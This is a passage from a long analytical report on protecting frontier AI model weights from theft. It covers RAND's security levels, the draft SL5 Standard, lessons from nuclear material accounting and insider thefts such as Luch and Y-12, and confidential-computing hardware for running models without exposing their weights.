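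Nevo recommended three steps, the first of which is to keep all copies in a central system that controls access, records every interaction and prevents simple copying. At SL2, RAND tolerates untracked copies on a company's internal servers if they follow the same security rules as other copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations. Anyone who needs another copy, for a new data centre for example, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive, for a number of copies fixed in advance. A fleet with 6,250 running copies could presumably still comply, because the aim is to control copies centrally rather than to limit their number.

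The next step is to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each one would never steal the weights. If all 50 can read the files, the chance that none of them would steal is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The 2% is a guess, and much higher than the 1 in 10,000 a year used earlier for illustration. But it is meant to cover bribery, extortion and ideology, and few executives could be much surer than that about 50 people.

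Nevo also conceded that developers do, in some sense, need hundreds of people to have access. The last step is meant to resolve this conflict. A copy-resistant interface returns a model's results without letting the user read out its weights. If most staff work through one, a developer can let many people use the weights while limiting who can read them to a small group.

### Three ways to resist copying

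Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, even authorized users are not allowed to read a copy of the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They must use an interface that the security team has approved, and RAND suggested three kinds.

With the first kind, users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. Inference is the simplest such function. Trusted researchers could also fine-tune a model through two functions. One runs the model on their inputs and returns the final layer's outputs. The other takes gradients, which describe how those outputs should change, and passes them back through the model.

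Such functions are hard to review because one that looks harmless can still expose the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a user can call it repeatedly to collect the whole model. A 2-terabyte model that uses two bytes per weight has a trillion weights, and a program making a million calls a second would collect them all in under 12 days. RAND gave a subtler example involving the loss function, a formula used in training to score how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. An engineer who can write any loss function and see the scores can use them to extract the weights.

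The second kind of interface gives researchers more freedom by letting them run any code they like on a secure server. The server limits the total amount of data it sends back, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. Nevo acknowledged that this would be a nuisance. A chart sent as an image uses a lot of data, so researchers would need tools that send only the numbers and draw the chart on their own computers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

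The third kind, a room with an isolated network, is the closest to a vault. Inside, engineers can read the weights freely and produce as much output as they want, but no storage device may enter or leave. Nevo had some interpretability research in mind for this room, though people disagree about whether even that research needs such free access.

RAND limited the second kind to 100 people and the third to 50, and allowed only 20 people to make copies of the weights. These limits are well below the hundreds that Nevo described but above the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. Developers would also have to rebuild some of their tools, because many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give the user the full weights and so fit none of the three kinds.

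### Rising requirements from SL3 to SL5

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the main additions that concern access to weights:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
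| Interfaces | Reviewed functions, limited output or an isolated room | Special hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Outside connections to the isolated network for production-critical uses only |
| Limit on outgoing data | For one kind of interface | For all continuous connections, in hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| People | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Further approval before any one or two people can physically reach the weights | No one alone with the system |
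| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Some of these requirements fit badly with how companies serve models today. At SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights, and the machines that store them may not be shared with other organizations. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the isolation requirement at SL4, though a more specialized service might. SL4 also requires screening comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the armed forces use for people who work with nuclear weapons.

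At SL5, RAND allowed the copies that do the model's everyday work to leave the isolated network, but only inside sealed devices modelled on the chips that hold secret keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI models and concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts also disagreed about whether the upper levels were worth pursuing. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

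### A research request under the SL5 Standard

The most complete design so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft adapts the NIST catalogue of security controls and is designed to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

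Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know which parts of an unreleased model become active when it writes insecure code. The protected system includes the office. The developer runs an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks, and staff can use it only from a Red Zone, a hardened area that follows US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secret information. The researcher enters through two interlocking doors and may not bring in a phone or any other wireless device.

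Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only people with the highest of the developer's five clearances, which is for custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort. Taken literally, the rule means that our researcher must either hold that clearance or be escorted all day by someone who does. A developer with 300 researchers on the network would have to clear most of them at the top level or hire many escorts. Clearance to enter a room does not give access to the weights, but the rule seems too strict for an office that holds no weights.

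The researcher writes the experiment on the SL5 Network, where people can try new code fairly freely. If the experiment needs a public collection of programs, the data must first go through a separate staging area, where automated systems check it for content designed to corrupt or trick a model and human reviewers handle doubtful cases. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably detects such content when the attacker is sophisticated.

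The model is kept in a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines within one facility. Only these machines may hold the protected weights, so training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals all take place there. They may run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. Researchers therefore have to submit finished programs, and if the results raise a question that a program cannot answer, they have to submit another.

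The signed program then runs on accelerators meant to hide the weights even from their host servers, though current chips do this only partly. Some operations also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The developer also decides which operations need two approvals. Copying a model is an obvious candidate, but requiring two approvals for every routine load would bring back the careless approvals described earlier.

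The experiment may produce terabytes of measurements, but the hardware caps how fast data can leave the enclave. The program therefore has to summarize the measurements inside and send out something small, such as a table of the most active parts. For ordinary requests to a model, the draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning and sending out only the answer. The cap is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. This works only if the weights are much larger than the results people need, and the draft leaves the speed limit to be worked out.

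### Why large transfers travel by hand

A developer may set up several enclaves, but each must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect one directly to another. If an enclave spanned two cities, its machines would need a very fast link, and an attacker who broke into that link might be able to steal the weights. Ordinary traffic between sites on the SL5 Network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several such devices in a row would withstand an attack by a leading state.

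Anything too large for the cap therefore has to travel on encrypted physical media, much as OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases. This is slow and could make training across several sites impractical. But it turns copying weights back into an event people can schedule, watch and record. The two-person rule works much better for a courier carrying a box of drives than for a server that loads weights automatically.

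### What carries over from nuclear security

The draft keeps several nuclear measures almost unchanged. The enclave is inside a protected network, which is inside a guarded building, as a material access area is inside a larger protected area. Two people must be present, visitors need escorts, and the developer screens people more thoroughly the closer they get to the weights. The draft also keeps the idea that exposed material needs a faster response. Under the intelligence agencies' rules that it adopts, guards have 15 minutes to answer an alarm if the secret material is in an approved container and five minutes if it is in the open.

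Screening is probably the weakest of these borrowed measures. A private company cannot investigate people as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company's checks could ever be good enough for SL5. Nevo's proposal for a national programme, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, suggests that US agencies develop the screening for AI staff. That might require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

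Consolidation carries over only in part. Each enclave stays in one place, but the draft sets no maximum number of enclaves, and each new one adds another full copy of the weights to guard.

Other nuclear measures have had to change because the weights stay in use. A vault protects its contents by staying shut, but an enclave keeps running, so it restricts what its machines can do. Instead of a second technician watching the first handle the can, as in a plant, reviewers check the code before it runs, because nobody could follow the computation as it happens. The cap on outgoing data replaces the searches at the exit.

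Material accountancy has no real equivalent for model weights, because copying them removes nothing from the inventory. The closest measure is the bandwidth accounting the draft calls for, which records how much data has left the enclave but not whether that data contained weights.

### A draft for internal use

The SL5 Standard is a partial plan. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and proposed small pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. A working pilot would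 be much better evidence for this view than any standard.

The draft is intended mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, such a company would probably earn more from what its models discover internally than from selling access to them, which would make it easier to give up an internet connection. But the protection may come too late even for this use. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, developers seem likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes.

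The SL5 Network has no parts that the public can reach, so it could not run a chatbot for customers on the open internet. Before the draft appeared, its first author, Lisa Thiergart, asked in the talk *Security* whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft does allow inference for a developer's own staff, but for everyone else the main proposal is still RAND's sealed devices.

A developer could get around this by keeping its most capable model in an enclave and selling a weaker one, since the draft lets lower-risk models run elsewhere. The two models would need different weights, though, unlike Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights.

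## The view that fissile material in processing is the better comparison

Both views so far compare model weights with plutonium in a vault. On a third view, a model in service is more like plutonium in a working plant, where people handle it every day as powder or liquid. Such plants have had serious security problems too. The specialists who gathered the evidence for this view were writing about uranium and plutonium, so applying it to model weights is an inference. If this view is right, securing something in constant use is an old problem, and AI developers have as much to learn from processing plants as from vaults.

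### How much material sits idle

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) puts the world's stock at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. That total covers highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor and plutonium separated from spent fuel.

| Tonnes, start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
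| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |

These categories describe what governments may do with the material, which is only loosely related to where it is. The panel does not split the first row between warheads and stores. The 140 tonnes of uranium in the second row include reserves for naval and research reactors, along with American material waiting to be diluted. There is no separate figure for material in processing.

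Other details suggest most of the plutonium is idle. Most of the 49 tonnes the United States has set aside from weapons use is still in weapon components. Britain stores 140.9 tonnes, some of it for other countries, and the amount it owns stayed at 116.8 tonnes from 2023 to 2024, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). India is an exception because its roughly 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium go into fuel for its first breeder reactor.

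A very large reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year. That is 1.4% of the world's separated plutonium, and the plant would have much less than that in its pipes and tanks at any one time. So by weight, most fissile material is probably locked away, as is usually assumed.

The amount of fissile material is a poor guide to the risk of theft, though. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2016 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that a building with 100 tonnes of material carries essentially the same risk as a building with 10, because either holds more than thieves could carry away. Adding another site does increase the risk, because it brings its own mistakes and insiders. The same reasoning applies to a small amount of material that many people handle.

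### Sealed cans and loose powder

Nuclear accountants distinguish items, such as fuel assemblies and sealed cans, from loose bulk material. Staff can count items, but they have to weigh, sample and analyse bulk material, and each of these steps adds some error.

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel assemblies in acid and produces cans of plutonium oxide. Staff can count the assemblies and the cans, but in between the material is in bulk form and they depend on measurements. They also start from an estimate, since nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly.

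The reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan shows how much the expected and measured amounts of plutonium can differ. In 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less than it should have received, nearly 3% of all the plutonium it had processed. A few months later officials attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the fuel's metal casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, doubted that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

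A weight file is an item, and it is unusually easy to check because software can compare every bit of it with the original. The closest thing to bulk material in a data centre is the outgoing data. Most of it is legitimate, and a developer has to estimate how much of it should be there.

### Where the stolen material came from

Few thefts of weapon-usable material are on the public record. In *Beyond Crises* (2012), Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, counted 18 cases of theft or loss that governments had confirmed to the IAEA for 1993 to 2007. Three were accidental losses, and five of the 15 deliberate cases involved less than a gram. Adding later seizures and a few thefts that governments never confirmed to the agency, he arrived at about 20 well-documented cases.

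No exact count exists of how many of these involved bulk material, but Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, concluded that plants processing bulk uranium or plutonium appear to be the source of nearly all the weapon-usable material that police have seized. When workers regularly handle powders or liquids, an insider can remove a little at a time without anyone noticing. Digges (2002) similarly quoted Russia's chief nuclear regulator as saying that recorded losses most often involved factories that prepare fuel, though much of the lost material was ordinary reactor uranium.

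Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders had carried out or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material without the plant noticing, which they also regarded as a sign of insiders. That is reasonable, but it is an inference from the lack of an alarm. According to Bunn, the armed response force did not act before the thief had finished in any of the known thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

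If most of the material is idle and most thefts come from processing, a kilogram in processing must be at far greater risk than a kilogram in a vault. There are several reasons for caution, however:

- **The sample is small and skewed.** It includes only material that somebody recovered or reported.
- **Many of the cases go back to Russia in the 1990s.** Wages there had collapsed and plants had weak security. American and French forensic analysis traced three later seizures to one stockpile, which officials believe came from the Mayak plant in the Urals, Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported. So one bad plant can account for several cases.
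- **Storage sites have lost material too.** Two Russian sailors stole 1.8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a store at the Andreeva Guba naval base, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*.

More than half of the thefts that governments have reported to the IAEA since 1993 happened during authorized transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). This also seems to point towards transport, but the IAEA's database covers all radioactive material, and most of those thefts were of radioactive sources useless for a nuclear weapon.

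### The Luch theft

The best-documented case took place in 1992 at Luch, a research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked there for more than 25 years. His duties included weighing and accounting for highly enriched uranium and dispensing it to research teams, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*.

Between May and September, Smirnov took 50 to 70 grams of uranium at a time when his colleagues went out to smoke. The laboratory's rules allowed for some "irretrievable loss" during processing, and there were no detectors at the doors, according to Frontline's interview page *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong. He carried the uranium out in small vials and kept it in a jar on his balcony. PBS reported that he wanted to buy a stove and a refrigerator, and that inflation had eroded his pay.

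Smirnov accumulated about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which would have taken between 21 and 30 trips. It contained about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a twentieth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The plant never noticed the loss. Police found the uranium only after arresting him in October on suspicion of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

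A better vault would have made no difference, because dispensing the uranium was Smirnov's job. A second person in the room or a radiation detector at the exit would have made the theft much harder. Better accounting might also have helped, since the missing 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235 was well over the 300 grams above which American rules can require an investigation. But Smirnov helped to keep the accounts and knew how much loss they allowed.

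Some insiders also work together, and a two-person rule gives little protection if both people are in on the theft. In 1998 a group of employees at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Yet Bunn and Sagan noted that none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible.

### The intrusion at Y-12

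The fortified uranium storehouse at Y-12 in Tennessee is about as close to a pure vault as a nuclear site gets. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around it. They hammered on its outer wall and defaced it with paint and blood, but did not get inside.

The alarms worked, but the guards did not respond properly. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes repeated failures at a site that planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists broke in had been out of order for about six months. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another did not notice the intruders on the feed from a movable camera. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was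 maintenance work, and the first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards seem to have grown tired of checking them. Careless approval of routine commands and model loads has the same cause. Keeping material in storage does not prevent this carelessness, and a quiet site may even encourage it.

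Luch lost uranium without any alarm going off, while the intrusion at Y-12 set off many alarms but led to no loss. This is not a fair test of vaults against processing plants. Luch was a poor institute in a collapsing economy, and the activists at Y-12 wanted to protest, so they never tested how long the building could keep out people determined to get in. The intrusion does show that a vault can give some protection even when the guards fail, because its walls take time to breach. Material in open process equipment has less protection if the guards fail.

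### The accountancy problem

Even an honest and careful plant may be unable to tell whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity" and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT argued that it could not do this at large plants. Lyman gives the formula Miller used:

smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium handled between inventories

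Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, takes one inventory a year and has a measurement error of 1%. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, so it will vary by about that much from year to year even if the true loss is zero.

The 3.29 is the sum of two equal parts. To limit false alarms to 5%, the plant sets its alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. But a true loss of 132 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. Rounding the total to 3.3 standard deviations gives 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

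A thief who took exactly 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%, so the yearly inventory would be practically useless for detecting the theft.

Miller's own figure for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which Japan was then planning, was 246 kilograms. With the same 1% error, this corresponds to about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the two calculations agree. The IAEA once used a relaxed goal based on this formula but dropped it in the early 1990s. Lyman suspected that one effect of dropping it was to hide how poor the method was.

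The IAEA has to catch governments diverting their own material, while a plant's operator and national regulator have to catch thieves. But both tasks depend on many of the same measurements, and Miller argued that strict international goals would help keep national systems strict enough to deter insiders.

### More frequent balances

One reply to Miller is to close the books more often. Near-real-time accounting does this by measuring material while it is still in the process. Less plutonium passes through between two balances, so the same percentage error hides less of it:

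| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation at 1% | Loss that accounting can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.1 kg |

Miller accepted that weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But the table is optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring the material still inside the equipment. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the plant cannot stop for one every week and has to rely on these less exact measurements for its weekly balances.

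Slow theft is harder to catch. A thief who took 8 kilograms over a year would need only 154 grams a week, which is about three of Smirnov's vials and a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. If the weekly errors were independent, they would partly cancel when the weekly gaps were added up, and the smallest detectable loss over a year would be about 37 kilograms. If every week had the same error, for instance because of a badly calibrated instrument, nothing would cancel and the smallest detectable loss would be 264 kilograms again.

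Losses are easier to detect at smaller plants. A technical study in the NRC's files found that plants handling up to about 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year could meet their detection goals for sudden losses, and for slow losses if engineers designed the plants to detect them. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year would need additional measures.

A large plant can get some of the same benefit by keeping separate accounts for small areas. At an error of 1%, the plant can reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms from an area as long as no more than about 240 kilograms pass through it between balances. Separate accounts also narrow down where a loss happened, which makes an alarm easier to resolve and the material easier to recover, as NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting Reform Amendment* (1995) explains.

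Near-real-time accounting has a mixed record. Operators at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and European inspectors wrote in 2001 that their system was fully operational. A pipe there later leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accounting staff were the first to notice a problem, before any safety instrument gave a warning, but far too late to stop a thief. The operator then said it had not designed the accounts to track material in near real time.

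### Seals, cameras and detectors

The other reply is that inspectors do not have to rely on accounting alone. They also use containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals, cameras and radiation detectors that show whether material has moved. If every route out of a plant has a detector, a large error in the books matters less.

These devices have weaknesses. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspection. They also describe a security expert who got a radioactive test sample past a detector in three of five attempts, although the manufacturer had been confident that the detector would catch it.

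Ordinary work can weaken such checks too. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff leaving the vault area passed through a sensitive American detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, medical isotope production in a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector. Staff switched it off on those days, and any insider planning a theft would have known this.

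Automating a plant lowers costs, reduces workers' exposure to radiation and keeps people away from the material. But IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling may also put the material out of inspectors' reach. Developers face a similar trade-off. A server that loads weights automatically keeps staff away from the file, but a reviewer then depends on software to know what the server did.

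### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

A fuel plant at Tokai, separate from the reprocessing plant there, shows what happens when an operator cannot account for all its material and does not want to stop operating. The plant made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, staff found that a lot of powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets used to handle plutonium.

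The operator worked with Los Alamos on instruments to measure this "holdup" without taking the equipment apart, but the measurements were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the plutonium unaccounted for had reached 69 kilograms, so the uncertainty was just over 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium was probably in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that enough for a bomb had been removed.

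The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. The operator balked until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the gap public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant down, replaced equipment and spent about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms. Lyman reports no sign of theft, but nearly ruling it out took more than two years after the disclosure and required closing the plant.

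The Tokai operator could stop processing, as American accounting rules assume a plant can, but only at great expense and after public pressure. A developer whose customers expect answers at any hour would be similarly reluctant to take a model offline, so it would do well to decide in advance which alarms justify doing so.

### What carries over to weights

Developers can borrow several measures from processing plants to protect a model in service. The first is to monitor the process as well as the stock. At Luch, the gap was the few minutes when one person was alone with the uranium. The closest equivalent for a developer is an administrator who can read a server's memory alone. Code review and two-person approval for such access address that gap.

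Small balance areas also have a fairly direct equivalent, which is to meter outgoing data separately for each group of machines. There is then less legitimate traffic to hide a theft in, and an alarm shows which group to investigate. Someone who knows the threshold could still stay below it for months, as Smirnov did with the permitted loss. The thief would need patience, though, because a fraction of the weights will not normally run. Part of a model is therefore worth much less than the same share of the uranium for a bomb, which can be added to other uranium.

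Exit checks are harder to carry over to model weights. Plutonium gives off radiation that a detector can recognize, but a thief can encrypt stolen weights so that they look like any other encrypted data. A cap on how much data can leave, like the one in the SL5 draft, does not depend on recognizing what the data contains.

Material accounting does not work for weights, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. A plutonium plant that loses enough material will eventually find a shortfall in its accounts, even if the loss must reach 264 kilograms before the plant can be sure. Security for weights therefore has to rely entirely on checks on the process and the exit.

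The comparison may also understate how exposed model weights are. Smirnov worked in one laboratory at one institute, and Tokai's plutonium was in one plant's gloveboxes. The nuclear record contains nothing like thousands of complete copies of the same asset running in several companies' buildings. Experience at processing plants shows that regular handling weakens access controls, and the much wider access to a deployed model could weaken them further.

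Nuclear specialists seek to limit the handling of material as well as monitor it better. The Belfer Center recommended reducing the use, bulk processing and transport of weapon-usable material, and the number of sites that hold it, to the minimum whose benefits outweigh the costs and risks. A developer would apply the same test before giving a copy of the weights to a new site, partner or research team.

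## Whether a model can run without its weights being readable

The three views rest on different assumptions about hardware. A model in service is constantly exposed, as the first view holds, if anyone who controls a server can read the weights in its memory. But if only the accelerator can read them, a developer can keep the model running while denying access to most of the administrators and cloud staff who could now get to the weights.

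A machine running a model has to read the model's weights, because it multiplies the inputs by them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of Claude, concludes that the machine needs full access to the unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but it is not yet fast enough for large models. The practical question is therefore whether hardware can hide the weights from every person and all other software while the accelerator uses them.

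### From encrypted file to running model

Confidential computing does the work inside a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. A server would load and run a model in six steps:

1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights and can then keep the file in ordinary storage.
2. **Attestation.** The server asks a separate service, the key broker, for a single-use challenge. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it, together with the challenge, using a key built into the chip at the factory. The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old proof.
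3. **Key release.** The broker checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the developer's list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open.
4. **Decryption.** The accelerator decrypts the weights into its own memory.
5. **Computation.** The accelerator uses the weights as it normally would, but with debugging tools and performance counters switched off, because they could reveal what is inside.
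6. **Transfer.** The accelerator encrypts whatever it sends to other chips or back to the host, the ordinary processor that manages the server.

In the fourth step, the key may go straight to the accelerator, in which case the host only passes along data it cannot read. Or the host may decrypt the weights in its own protected area and encrypt them again for the accelerator. Anyone who breaks into that area then also gets the model.

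### A key in place of the vault

With this arrangement, the key, rather than the weights, belongs in a vault. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a 2-terabyte model is about 60 billion times larger. A developer can store the key in dedicated hardware and require several people to act together to change how it is used, much as certificate authorities protect their root keys.

In the earlier illustration, the broker would handle all 100,000 loads of the weights a year automatically, and people would approve only changes to its list of acceptable software and chips. If the developer updated its serving software once a week, people would make 52 approvals a year, about as many as the vault openings in the same illustration. Three updates a day would require nearly 1,100 approvals, and the reviewers might start to approve them carelessly.

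This arrangement only partly resembles a chip that signs messages without releasing its key, because here the broker does release the key. Every group of accelerators that receives it ends up holding the whole model in readable form. Secrecy then depends on the accelerators, which are much harder to secure than a signing chip because they run large programs that change often. A thief who gets both the key and the encrypted file has the model permanently, because the developer can re-encrypt only its own copies.

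A developer can use a key to keep some control over weights that have left its buildings. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the customer's machines must prove they meet those conditions before a broker releases the key. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. With a scheme like this, OpenAI could have kept some control over o3 after delivering it to Los Alamos, though the laboratory's isolated network would have needed its own broker.

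The public demonstration does little to show that the standard works. It runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which is more relevant, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

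### What the chips protect in 2026

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 survey by elsiejang1, found that only Nvidia's accelerators had publicly documented on-chip support for confidential computing. Google has since announced a chip of its own.

| Accelerator | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Isolation and attestation on the chip | No support for large-scale training |
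| Nvidia Blackwell | Also encrypts traffic between GPUs | Relies partly on the host processor |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Covers a full rack of GPUs | Does not cover traffic between racks |
| Google TPUs up to version 7 | Checks on start-up software; protected host processors | No documented memory encryption on the chip |
| Google TPU 8tx | Secure enclave in the hardware | Announced in November 2026, not yet on sale |
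| Amazon Trainium | Servers designed to keep Amazon's staff out | No documented equivalent of Nvidia's protection |

The protected zone's limit of one rack matters much more for training than for inference. At 16 chips per copy, a rack of 72 GPUs has room for four copies of the 2-terabyte model, so each copy can serve customers entirely within the protected zone. A training run on tens of thousands of accelerators covers hundreds of racks. Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's protection does not encrypt traffic between racks, and that one unprotected machine is enough to break the whole system's isolation.

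Google has been slow to offer a confidential TPU. Google DeepMind listed such chips as part of its highest security level in May 2024, according to elsiejang1. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google's confidential chip, the TPU 8tx, is meant for governments and regulated companies, and that its enclave isolates both customers' data and model weights. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the chip as suited to confidential inference and small-scale training, and still lists it as "coming soon".

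Amazon instead relies on its Nitro servers, which have no mechanism that would let an employee read a customer's machine or the data sent to its accelerators, according to a company blog post that AWSInsider (2024) quoted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified this design. But it doesn't protect the weights from the developer's own administrators. Amazon has enclaves for that purpose, which have historically run only on the host processor. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, such an enclave must present a valid attestation before it can request a model's key. The example uses an ordinary server with 150 gigabytes of storage, which is far too small for a frontier model.

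These differences matter especially to Anthropic because it runs Claude on three families of chips, and a thief could steal the weights from whichever is least protected. Anthropic could restrict its most sensitive weights to chips with confidential computing, but doing so would reduce its flexibility and resilience somewhat.

The slowdown seems bearable, although estimates vary. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of normal, while Jain and colleagues cite studies that found 10–20% more delay. Both could be right, since the slowdown depends on the model and on how much data crosses the encrypted links. To make up for a 2% loss, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 2,000 more. If each request took 10–20% longer and tied up the chips for all of that time, the fleet would need 10,000 to 20,000 more. That would be expensive, but still a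 fraction of what the fleet costs.

### Reliance on the host

Thiergart and colleagues list several ways in which these chips fall short of SL5. For example, Blackwell depends on a protected area in the host processor to isolate its memory and check its code. They want the accelerator to do both itself and to block the host from accessing its memory, even when the request comes from an administrator with full privileges. Chip makers have to build this in from the start, so developers must ask for it years before they need it. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require trusting the host.

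Google's new TPU 8tx chip may have a similar weakness. It uses AMD host processors, while Google's other eighth-generation TPUs use the company's own Axion processor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests the likely reason is that Google's audited confidential-computing software runs only on x86 processors such as AMD's. If the enclave's security depends on the host, a flaw in AMD's protection could expose the weights.

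### Attacks by someone at the machine

Chip vendors generally do not promise that confidential computing will withstand physical attacks. In 2025, researchers defeated the confidential computing features of Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware with less than $1,000 of equipment. They had to physically attach equipment to a server, so an administrator working remotely could not have done the same.

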